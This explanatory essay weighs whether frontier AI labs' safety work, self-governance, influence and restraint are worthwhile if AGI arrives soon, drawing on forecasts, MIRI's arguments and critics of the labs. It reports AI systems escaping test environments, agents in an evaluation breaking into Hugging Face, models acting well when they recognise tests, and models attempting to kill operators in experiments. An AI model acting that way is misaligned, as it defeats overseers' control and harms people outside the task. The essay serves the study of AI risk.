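# Whether AI labs' efforts to steer development are worthwhile if AGI may arrive soon and without warning

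## The question, its terms and a way to weigh the answers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. The *frontier labs* are the handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general AI models and are trying to build AGI. They warn that AGI could do catastrophic harm as well as great good, and they say that their own actions can make its arrival safer. Critics reply that if AGI comes soon, on a date nobody can predict, these actions will come too late to matter or will add to the danger.

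Much of the dispute depends on when AGI will arrive. A research programme that needs fifteen years is of little use if AGI arrives in two, and a company that leads the field today may no longer exist in twenty years.

### Four kinds of steering

*Steering* is what a lab does to change how AGI turns out. It takes four forms: safety work, lab-led governance, influence on others, and restraint.

*Safety work* is research and engineering that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It covers testing, security and *alignment*, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. For example, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's two lines of defence against a system that knowingly acts against its developer's intent. The developer first tries to train an aligned model, using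 other AI systems to help people judge its outputs. In case that fails, the developer also monitors the model and restricts its access, much as a company guards against an employee it does not trust.

*Lab-led governance* means rules without legal force that a lab sets for itself or negotiates with other labs. The best-known example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to the capabilities of its models. In November 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, promised a report on where the company stands in relation to that policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

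Labs also seek *influence on others*, meaning rivals, governments and the public. Anthropic calls one version of this the *race to the top*, the hope that responsible practice at one lab will push its rivals to adopt it. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all frontier labs to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and US President Donald Trump did not, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports.

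*Restraint* means holding back training or release. *Pacing* is a moderate form of restraint in which labs slow gains in capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. OpenAI went further in September 2026 by pausing the training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported.

### What "unpredictably soon" means

A *timeline* is a person's probability distribution over the date AGI arrives, although forecasters often quote only the median, the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Saying that AGI may come unpredictably soon means that much of the probability falls in the next few years and that no agreed signal will mark the arrival.

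Forecasters disagree widely about the weight. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, issued a new forecast on 10 November 2026, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains it in detail. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a standing panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, pools the estimates of nearly 2,000 contributors. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) gives the platform's figures for early 2026.

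| Forecaster | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | *Superhuman AI Researcher*: a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, if nobody substantially slows development on purpose |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
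| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | A commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Experts: 80% before 2100 and, if so, a median of 2050. Superforecasters: 80% and 2047 |
| Metaculus, early 2026, in TechBullion | One system that passes a long adversarial Turing test, assembles a complicated model car, and scores highly on exam questions and programming problems | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |

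The milestones differ between rows. A Superhuman AI Researcher need only do AI research, whereas the Metaculus question requires robotic skill. The choice of definition can move a date by years even within one group of forecasters. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed a median of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

Definitions explain only part of the gap, because the groups also disagree about the pace of progress. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is, if anything, a higher bar than the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI, since it requires beating the top experts and not just the 90th percentile. Yet the AI Futures Project thinks it may well arrive before 2028. The institute's median expert gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 if it arrives before 2100 at all. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly a 20%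 chance by 2039.

Some of the disagreement may come from the timing of the answers. The institute's panel replied in April and May, before METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on a composite of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The finding is relevant to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. Anthropic had not reached that point. The Indian Express notes that human researchers still directed the work and used the models largely as assistants.

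The AI Futures Project's forecasts over 2026 show how fast a timeline can move. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an *Automated Coder* from late 2029 to mid-2028. At that milestone, an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that its authors' timelines had barely changed. After the METR report appeared, Eli Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher fell from about 2030 to 2027. The group inferred from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even the group's most aggressive model distribution had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

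The new forecast relies heavily on one report about one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lifland and colleagues also warn of possible modelling errors, though they think these are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. Their methods give different dates. Extrapolating from staff-reported productivity gains gives mid-2028, while their full model, once fitted to the 1.7-fold figure, gives a median of February 2027. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) accepts the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

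Forecasts of slow AI progress have recently been less accurate than forecasts of fast progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Those forecasts were about near-term capabilities, so their accuracy may not carry over to forecasts of AGI. Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2025, then moved the date to 2026. It seems fair to conclude that AGI has a substantial probability of arriving within a few years, but that nobody has grounds for confidence in a particular year.

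"Unpredictably soon" also means that AGI would arrive without a clear signal. Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its predictions for the coming twelve months with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (in English, "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), asks how anyone could score that prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids the problem by asking when more than half of its panel will agree that AGI exists, but the panel may not agree until some time after AGI arrives.

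People can disagree about whether even a written threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's policy contains one for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the policy alongside her colleagues' report and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much, and he deferred the company's own assessment to a later report. Outsiders have an even harder time judging, because someone who saw only the released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. The acceleration became clear only when METR included models that Anthropic had not released.

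### What early, unpredictable arrival changes

If AGI arrives early, labs will have less time for safety work, and different kinds of work will make sense. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI systems will exist by 2030, so they want an "anytime" approach, one that a lab could put into practice quickly if it had to. They favour measures that fit current training methods over approaches that might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time.

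If AGI arrives soon, today's labs are also more likely to build it. A newcomer has little chance of assembling the computing power, staff and money within two years. Over twenty years, new companies can overtake old ones, a government can take over the work, or there can be *consolidation*, a fall in the number of independent frontier developers through merger, failure, agreement or government action. A lab's work to reform itself matters more if that lab goes on to build AGI.

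Unpredictability makes it harder to recognise the right moment to act. A lab may sincerely plan to stop when its models become too dangerous and still misjudge when that is. Shah and colleagues assume that capabilities will not leap far ahead of gradual increases in computing power and research effort. However, they place no limit on how fast capabilities could advance in calendar time, because automated research could make those inputs grow very fast. Warning signs might then appear in the expected order but only weeks apart. Acting before the signs are clear is also risky, since a lab that slows down years too soon may lose its lead for nothing. Mowshowitz concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback in case the decisive events come later.

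### An expression for the value of lab efforts

Less time for safety work lowers the value of what labs do, while the likelihood that today's labs will be the builders raises it. A simple expression keeps track of both:

value = (sum over arrival dates of p × q × r) − h

*p* is the chance that AGI arrives at a given date, and *q* is the chance that a steered lab, one whose conduct these efforts have changed, builds it. *r* is the cut in catastrophic risk, in percentage points, if such a lab builds it. Catastrophic risk means the chance of a disaster such as mass death or a permanent loss of human control. If steering lowers that chance from 20% to 16%, *r* is 4. *h* is the risk, in percentage points, that the efforts themselves add. They might add risk by speeding up AI development or by creating *false assurance*, where visible safety work encourages people to believe a lab is safer than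 it is.

The product q × r is the *leverage* of the efforts at a given date, or how much good they do if AGI arrives then. Forethought, a research organisation, has tried to estimate how leverage varies with the date. The following numbers are invented and only show how the expression works.

| AGI arrives in | p | q | r | Leverage (q × r) | p × q × r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
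| 8 years | 0.4 | 0.6 | 4 | 2.4 | 0.96 |
| 20 years | 0.3 | 0.3 | 6 | 1.8 | 0.54 |

The last column adds up to 1.77 percentage points. If *h* is 1, the efforts help overall, with a value of 1.77 − 1 = +0.77. If arrival in two years were certain, *p* would be 1 for that date and 0 for the others. The value would then be 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the same efforts would do slight harm.

In this example, leverage peaks at the middle date. A lab with two years left is very likely to be the one that builds AGI, but it will have done little safety work. With twenty years it could do much more, but someone else will probably build AGI by then. Whether the efforts do net good or net harm also depends less on the timeline than one might expect. If *h* is 1 and the probabilities of the two later dates stay in a 4:3 ratio, the efforts do net harm only if the probability of arrival in two years exceeds about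 92%. Raising *h* from 1 to 1.8 has the same effect with the timeline unchanged. Someone who objects to lab efforts because AGI is near therefore needs a claim about *r* or *h* as well as a forecast.

The four terms are not independent. If labs hasten AGI, they also change *p*. In the example, moving 0.1 of probability from AGI in eight years to AGI in two subtracts 0.15 points, in addition to any harm counted in *h*. A race to the top would raise *q*, because more of the possible builders would be steered labs. Restraint by one lab alone could raise *r* and lower *q* if less careful rivals overtook it. Misjudging when to act lowers *r*, whenever AGI arrives.

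### Four positions

One camp holds that lab efforts come too late to matter, because with AGI only a few years away the achievable *r* is close to zero. Harsher critics say the efforts increase the danger, because by promising safety labs speed up the race and make it seem respectable, so that *h* outweighs any benefit. Defenders of the labs answer that early arrival makes their efforts more valuable, because a few existing companies will then build AGI and hardly anyone else will have time to affect the outcome. Others value the efforts only so far as they lead to binding limits, because they think competition will make labs abandon voluntary measures unless law or an enforceable agreement requires every developer to follow them.

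## The view that lab efforts come too late to matter

The best-known advocates of this view are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. The central claim of their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that people will, by default, lose control of any superhuman AI they build, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). MIRI worked mainly on technical safety research until about 2022, but has since acted on its pessimism by turning to raising the alarm, according to a fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2025).

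The argument is about *superintelligence*, meaning AI more intelligent than all humans. It matters for AGI because AGI could quickly become superintelligent through recursive self-improvement.

### The argument in five premises

1. Nobody knows how to align an AI system that is smarter than people.
2. Finding out requires steps that researchers must take in sequence, and money cannot compress them.
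3. Methods that work on weaker systems may fail on stronger ones.
4. The first serious failure may be irreversible.
5. One careless developer is enough.

If all five hold, labs are developing techniques for today's models, but they need a theory that nobody will finish in time. In the expression above, *r*, the reduction in catastrophic risk, would then be close to zero.

To support the first premise, Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment research to alchemy. In *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, part of the book's online supplement, they point out that if medieval alchemists had proposed half a dozen plans for turning lead into gold, all of them would have failed. Similarly, the fact that AI companies have several plans doesn't mean that one is likely to work. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, also in the supplement, they argue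 that xAI's idea of an AI that cares about truth above all else would still be lethal, because happy, free humans are not an efficient means of producing truths.

Few people at the labs would claim that alignment is solved, which is why Google DeepMind plans a second line of defence. It is much less clear whether a solution is far off. According to a review in Lawfare, the book leaves open how difficult alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) also fault the book for a lack of evidence, though they are defending their own AI company against the charge that its work will destroy the world.

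Soares argues for the second premise in *A note about differential technological development*, using a hypothetical case in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that 180 people could finish in five years by working in parallel. The other 100 come in four 25-year pieces that extra people can't speed up, so the project takes at least 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, the researchers finish with a year to spare. If AGI comes two years sooner, they fail, even if they have completed all 900 person-years of the parallel work.

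Soares made up these numbers and says that his real picture is more complex. His evidence for long sequences is the history of fields such as mathematical analysis and quantum physics. In his reading, a new generation sometimes had to grow up with a half-finished framework before anyone could move beyond it. He expects the same of work on basic concepts for understanding minds. Observing how current models behave is easier to divide among many people, so a lab can speed it up by hiring.

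One reader of the note objected that engineering parallelises well, citing the rapid technical progress of wartime. Another replied that wartime engineers had well-specified problems, whereas alignment researchers do not yet know what a solution would involve, even in principle. This reply weakens the wartime comparison, but it also weakens Soares's case, because researchers who cannot list the remaining steps cannot know whether they will take 25 years or five. Automated researchers might also complete those steps faster than people can.

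The third premise is that a developer can only test the systems it has, and a more capable system may behave differently. Yudkowsky and Soares note that current models sometimes try to kill their operators in controlled experiments, and that nobody can tell how much is role-play and how much is strategy. They add that today's models occasionally mistake tests for reality. A model that recognised a test could behave well during it and keep the same underlying tendency, so the lab would stop seeing worrying results without having fixed anything.

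The fourth premise rules out the usual remedy of learning from the failure and trying again. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draws a contrast with a failed spacecraft landing, after which the engineers have lost a few years and hundreds of millions of dollars but can build another craft. According to the book, nobody would be left to try again to control a superintelligence.

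Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate both premises with the submersible *Titan*. Its operator, OceanGate, fitted the carbon-fibre hull with acoustic sensors and strain gauges, and told critics that these would warn of a failure. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang, and the gauges recorded a permanent change in the hull. Nobody at the company recognised an emergency. After several more dives, the vessel imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that measurements are of little use without a theory of which readings are dangerous.

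But OceanGate also had advice it could have followed. In 2018 its director of marine operations refused to authorise crewed tests until someone had scanned the hull for flaws, and the company fired him. Better conduct by the company might have prevented the disaster, even with the theory it had. The example is therefore better evidence for the warning about measurements than for the claim that a developer's conduct makes no difference.

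The fifth premise would limit what a careful lab could achieve even if its own systems were safe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five developers each have an independent 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If steering raises one developer's chance to 95%, the overall chance rises to 0.8⁴ × 0.95, or about 39%. That developer's own risk falls by 15 percentage points, but overall risk falls by only 6. If one of the other four is certain to fail, overall risk doesn't fall at all. The calculation assumes that nobody can stop a rival's dangerous system, but defenders of the labs may hope that the first well-aligned AI would help to do so.

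### Which premises depend on the date

Early arrival most strengthens the argument that research won't be finished in time. If AGI is two years away, research that requires even three years of sequential steps will finish too late. *Have we already lost?* (2026) describes faster progress as bad news for any plan that needed more time, and also judges that ambitious technical research has largely been unsuccessful.

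The worry about stronger systems grows if progress is fast as well as early. A lab that spends two years with each generation of models can study how well its methods work as capabilities grow. If generations arrive weeks apart, a lab may have to rely on methods it has tested only on much weaker systems.

If a superintelligence killed everyone, there would be no second attempt, whether it happened in 2028 or 2060. The danger from a careless developer may even be smaller if AGI comes early, since few companies could build it by then.

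Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism therefore does not depend on short timelines. They think the field lacks the theory it needs, and they would expect labs to fail even in 2045 if it still lacked that theory. A milder view is that good work is under way but will not be ready in time. Someone who holds this view would change their mind if AGI turned out to be twenty years off.

### Why no alarm will sound

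Yudkowsky argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that a lab planning to do ordinary work now and take drastic measures when AGI is near would never take those measures.

He begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke filled a room while students filled out a questionnaire. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. A student alone responded 75% of the time, but a student with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Each person looked to the others to see whether there was an emergency, and saw people trying to look calm.

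A fire alarm solves this problem by creating *common knowledge*. Everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it too, so people can leave without looking foolish. This works even though an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. Yudkowsky predicts that nothing short of a running AGI will create the same common knowledge about AI. He expects warning signs, but thinks people will always be able to argue about what they mean.

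He argues that even the inventors of a technology often fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. He adds that people outside the leading project know even less, because the date depends on what the best-informed researchers know, not the average researcher.

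AI achievements are also ambiguous evidence of how close AGI is. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned something about AI, but also that chess needed less general intelligence than they had supposed. People can reinterpret every later success the same way.

Finally, Yudkowsky doubts that confident forecasts rest on any model of progress. At one conference he asked a panel of eminent researchers to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He also cites a 2017 survey of 352 researchers, led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. Respondents who were asked when all occupations would be fully automated said in 121 years, while those asked a similar question about all *tasks* said in 44. Readers of the essay pointed out that the first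 group had already answered questions about particular occupations, which may have pushed their final date back. Even so, a forecast that shifts by decades depending on how the question is asked is a poor basis for deciding when to act.

Yudkowsky adds a *law of continued failure*: an institution that has ignored a large and obvious problem will probably not respond well to the next sign of it. He compares waiting for better evidence to the way some donors planned to give "next year" and had the same plan a year later.

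Grace (2021) thinks this picture is too bleak. People worry about many risks and act on them without any alarm, and she does not think their concern is entirely out of proportion to the danger. She thinks embarrassment may make the public too slow to act, but does not paralyse everyone. MIRI's campaign seems to assume something similar. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes MIRI's bet that the public might rise up against AI if someone presented the case clearly and without hedging.

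### The warning signs of 2026

Events since the essay support the prediction that signs would be open to dispute. METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*, is the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. It stopped giving clear results just as those results became alarming. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but said its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

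Something similar happened with ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of environments that people can solve in full. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best frontier model scored 0.5% when the benchmark was released in March 2026. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that included features designed by OpenAI. OpenAI said the model had saturated the benchmark, while the foundation said it was not claiming the model was AGI. After a jump of more than 60 points in under six months, people were arguing over which score to use and what it meant.

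Labs have also tried to define their own warning signs. *The Problem*, MIRI's statement of its case, notes that Anthropic associated one of its safety levels with AI "unambiguously capable" of surviving and replicating indefinitely in the real world. That threshold is clear only because it comes so late. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" comes earlier but is already in dispute.

An accident might persuade people when benchmarks do not. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* uses *warning shot* to mean an event that could convince people who are waiting for more evidence, often by causing harm short of extinction. But in *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake and leave people time to respond. Such a disaster would almost certainly come from a much weaker system, so people could blame that system's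 particular flaws.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* says that society was mostly not waking up to AI risk, but that the incident might still be the jolt it needed.

Some later events count against Yudkowsky's view. He expected the heads of major AI research groups to go on ridiculing fears of extinction until the end, but several of them backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that 1,337 employees, including senior staff at all the major Western labs, asked the US government to help them pace AI progress. Labs also began publishing measures of how much of their own research they have automated. In September, Anthropic said that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI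 research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though it used its own models for the ratings.

None of this amounts to common knowledge. Trump and Huang did not back the call, and forecasters still disagree by decades. The first to act were mostly people inside the labs, which fits Yudkowsky's point that the best-informed people see a development coming before others do. He seems to have been right about the missing alarm but too pessimistic about what people would do without one. Evidence like this could be enough to start a plan that needs only a few companies to act, but probably not one that needs every government to agree.

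### Whether partial progress counts

Defenders of the labs can accept most of these premises and still argue that imperfect safety work lowers the risk. Better monitoring, for example, might catch one dangerous system in ten. A reader of Soares's note tried to quantify one partial gain. He guessed that each doubling of the time between understanding the basic shape of AGI and reaching strong superintelligence might be worth 0.5–1% of the value of the future. Another reader replied that this interval was probably negative, because people would build superintelligence before they understood it.

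Yudkowsky replies that risk does not fall smoothly as safety work improves. A participant in the same discussion quotes him as saying he would accept an AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in getting below near-certain death for everyone, and that a developer who managed that could get the risk under 5% with only slightly more effort. On this view, safety work that falls short of that threshold would not save anyone.

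Even so, each step of progress on an all-or-nothing problem has value in expectation, because nobody knows where the threshold lies. As an illustration, alignment progress could be scored from 0 to 100, with catastrophe certain below some threshold and 5% likely above it. For someone who thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, a lab's progress from 30 to 34 raises the chance of clearing it by 4 percentage points and cuts the expected risk of catastrophe by 4 × 0.95, or 3.8 points.

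To show that *r* is zero, Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show that the threshold is beyond anything the labs can reach in time. If it is certainly above 60, moving from 30 to 34 achieves nothing. Their comparison with alchemy is meant to show this, since no improvement in alchemy would have produced gold. Early arrival helps their case because labs can't get as far in less time, but it isn't evidence of where the threshold is.

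The value of slowing down depends on the same uncertainty. If the remaining research takes 25 years and AGI is three years away, a six-month pause by every lab would still leave the research far from finished, which helps explain why MIRI wants an immediate halt instead. If the research takes three years and AGI is two and a half years away, the same pause would allow enough time to finish it.

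## The view that lab efforts make the danger greater

A small chance that lab efforts will help makes them worth trying only if they do no harm. Some critics, many of them from within the AI safety community, think they do a great deal of harm, and a few have called on OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to shut down. In the expression above, *h* is the risk that the efforts themselves add. These critics think it is large, but if *r* is close to zero, even a small *h* makes the total negative.

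Critics argue that labs' efforts increase the danger in four ways: safety work makes models easier to sell, careful people start competing labs, good reputations attract talent and money, and visible safety teams weaken the demand for regulation.

### Safety work makes models easier to sell

Nobody would buy a household robot that occasionally injured a child, however well it cleaned. Engineers who fix the fault make the robot safer, but they also make it possible to sell.

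Critics say the same happened with language models. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. The resulting model is awkward to use because it tends to continue a text instead of following an instruction. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) helps to fix this by having people compare the model's outputs and then training the model to produce the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues published the technique in 2017 as a way to align AI systems with human preferences, and it later helped OpenAI turn its GPT models into products. Sales of such products pay for larger models, so critics conclude that a safety technique brought AGI closer.

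Safety work can also make a dangerous model look safe enough to release. A company bears only part of the harm from a worldwide catastrophe, so it will tend to accept more risk than society should. Suppose a company releases any model with a catastrophic risk of 5% or less, and holds back a model whose risk it estimates at 8%. If its safety team then halves that risk, the company releases the model, and the risk to the public rises from zero to 4%. If the company would have released the model at 8% anyway, the same work halves the risk to the public.

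Labs do sometimes hold back. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and into real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). In a case like this, better safeguards allow the work to resume.

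However, this argument is in tension with another common criticism of the labs. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. The more strongly competition forces labs to release whatever they have, the less often a release will depend on safety work.

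The effect also depends on the kind of work. A company has its own reasons to stop a chatbot from insulting customers, so a researcher who joins to do that adds little to safety or speed. Theoretical work on much more capable systems has no buyers yet, so it is less likely to speed up sales and less likely to get done without people who care about the danger.

Speeding up AGI does more harm if it is already close, because a month is 1/24 of the remaining time if AGI is two years away, but only 1/240 if it is twenty years away. Thezvi reports in *AI #194* that Christiano spoke in November 2026 of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months", though thezvi thinks many people have moved their forecasts too far. If Christiano is right, losing a month could be very serious. But safety work that increases sales is slow to produce larger models, because companies first have to turn the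 revenue into chips and data centres. A feature that makes a model easier to sell in late 2026 may do little to speed up a system that arrives in 2027.

### A careful newcomer is still a competitor

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start a company whose stated priority was safety. A lab needs frontier models to study their dangers, money to train them, and products to raise that money. Its rivals then have a reason to cut their own testing short, because one more company might overtake them. Some of the rivals' staff lose faith in their employers and start another lab.

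*It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, an April Fools' satire, mocks this cycle. It proposes, as a "radical and novel move", that Anthropic's safety staff leave to start a safer lab under a nonprofit board that can fire the chief executive, a structure OpenAI already had. The new lab would also have a voluntary safety policy, which it could abandon if the race became too competitive.

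Distrust between labs makes the competition worse. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that people at the company understand the risks well but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they think they must get there first (thread printed in Turkish in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*). If two labs believe this about each other, both will race even if both would rather slow down. According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, Coxon also spoke of what sometimes feels like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help to justify pushing ahead.

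Defenders answer that someone else would have built the same systems if the careful labs had never existed. Critics doubt this because the founders of the leading labs believed in AGI when most investors thought it a fringe idea, and without them the field might have taken decades longer to get this far.

That is plausible for the 2010s but much less so now. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised US$81 billion in November 2026 in the largest stock-market flotation ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, investors would probably back its staff elsewhere or fund its rivals. No one can now undo any harm the founders did in 2021, so that harm does not belong in *h*, which counts only the risk that continuing the efforts would add. Even if founding Anthropic was a mistake, it does not follow that its safety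 staff should quit.

If AGI arrives soon, new entrants are less of a worry because they have little time to catch up, but existing rivals have more to lose by falling behind. A lab can spend six extra months on testing and catch up later if AGI is far off, but when AGI is close, those six months may decide who builds it. Every lab then has a stronger reason to skip a test.

### Good reputations attract talent and money

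A lab known for caution can recruit people who would refuse to work for a reckless one. Some of them do safety work, but others make the models more capable. HCAMag's *Anthropic researcher quits, warning AI could 'kill us all'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's reputation for safety drew Coxon, who worked on pretraining, to the company in 2026. Such a reputation also helps a lab raise money. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* notes that wealthy supporters of AI safety invested in Anthropic early on, and that the company built one of the largest AI platforms partly by arguing that it puts responsible development first.

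The harm depends on what these people would have done otherwise. Coxon came to Anthropic from OpenAI, so his move didn't add a capabilities researcher to the race. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply taken in the risks, so a defender of Anthropic could count the move as a small gain. The critics' argument applies to recruits who would otherwise have stayed out of the industry. If two in ten recruits would have stayed out and the other eight would have joined a rival, a good reputation adds two people to the race and moves eight to a lab that may be more careful.

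Many safety researchers see their own work this way. Benton describes people who fear taking part in enormous harm if they continue, but also fear that less conscientious staff will replace them if they stop.

If AGI is two years away rather than decades, a researcher who regrets joining or leaving a lab may not have time to change course. Coxon has wavered over his own decision to leave. At Stanford University on 9 November, where he argued for slower AI development, he said he wasn't sure he had been right to leave and might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. Ten days later he told the news agency AFP that there was not enough time for safety research and that only political action would slow the companies down.

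### Visible safety work creates false assurance

A lab depends on staff who can leave, customers who can stop buying, and regulators who can shut it down. Few of these people can inspect the lab's models, so they judge its safety by what they can see, such as a safety team, published research and a policy document. This impression may be very different from how safe the lab is. Critics conclude that safety researchers mostly make the lab look safer. They argue that people then see less need for limits on AI development, although limits would reduce the danger far more than the research does.

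Suppose a safety team cuts catastrophic risk by 1 percentage point, while a strict law would cut it by 20. The team does net harm if its presence lowers the chance of the law passing by more than 5 percentage points. Someone who thinks that nobody can make AGI safe at the current pace would put the team's benefit near zero, and would conclude that the team does net harm even if it makes the law only slightly less likely.

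Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, accuses Anthropic of "tractability washing", or making the safety problem look more solvable than it is. He accepts that its employees are genuinely concerned, but argues that "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Rob Miles, a YouTuber who debated him, thought Anthropic was well placed to handle the problem, but said it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

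Outsiders may not be able to tell a good safety team from a bad one, which weakens the argument. If Anthropic's best safety researchers quit, the company could replace them with weaker ones and look just as reassuring while being less safe. A lab with no safety staff could still publish a safety policy and advertise itself as responsible. So even if false assurance is a real problem, it may not be a reason for any particular researcher to leave.

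Good safety work can also alarm people. A team that finds a dangerous capability and publishes the result makes its employer look less safe. Critics reply that even this can serve as advertising, because employing people to watch for dangerous abilities implies that the company has a powerful product.

The sooner AGI arrives, the less time there is to correct a false impression of safety. Suppose a law takes 18 months to pass and come into force, and false assurance delays the start of that process by a year. If AGI is twenty years away, the public goes without the law's protection for an extra year but still gets it long before AGI arrives. If AGI is two years away, the law comes into force six months after AGI arrives instead of six months before.

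### What the resignations of 2026 show

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026, writing of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he said their safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

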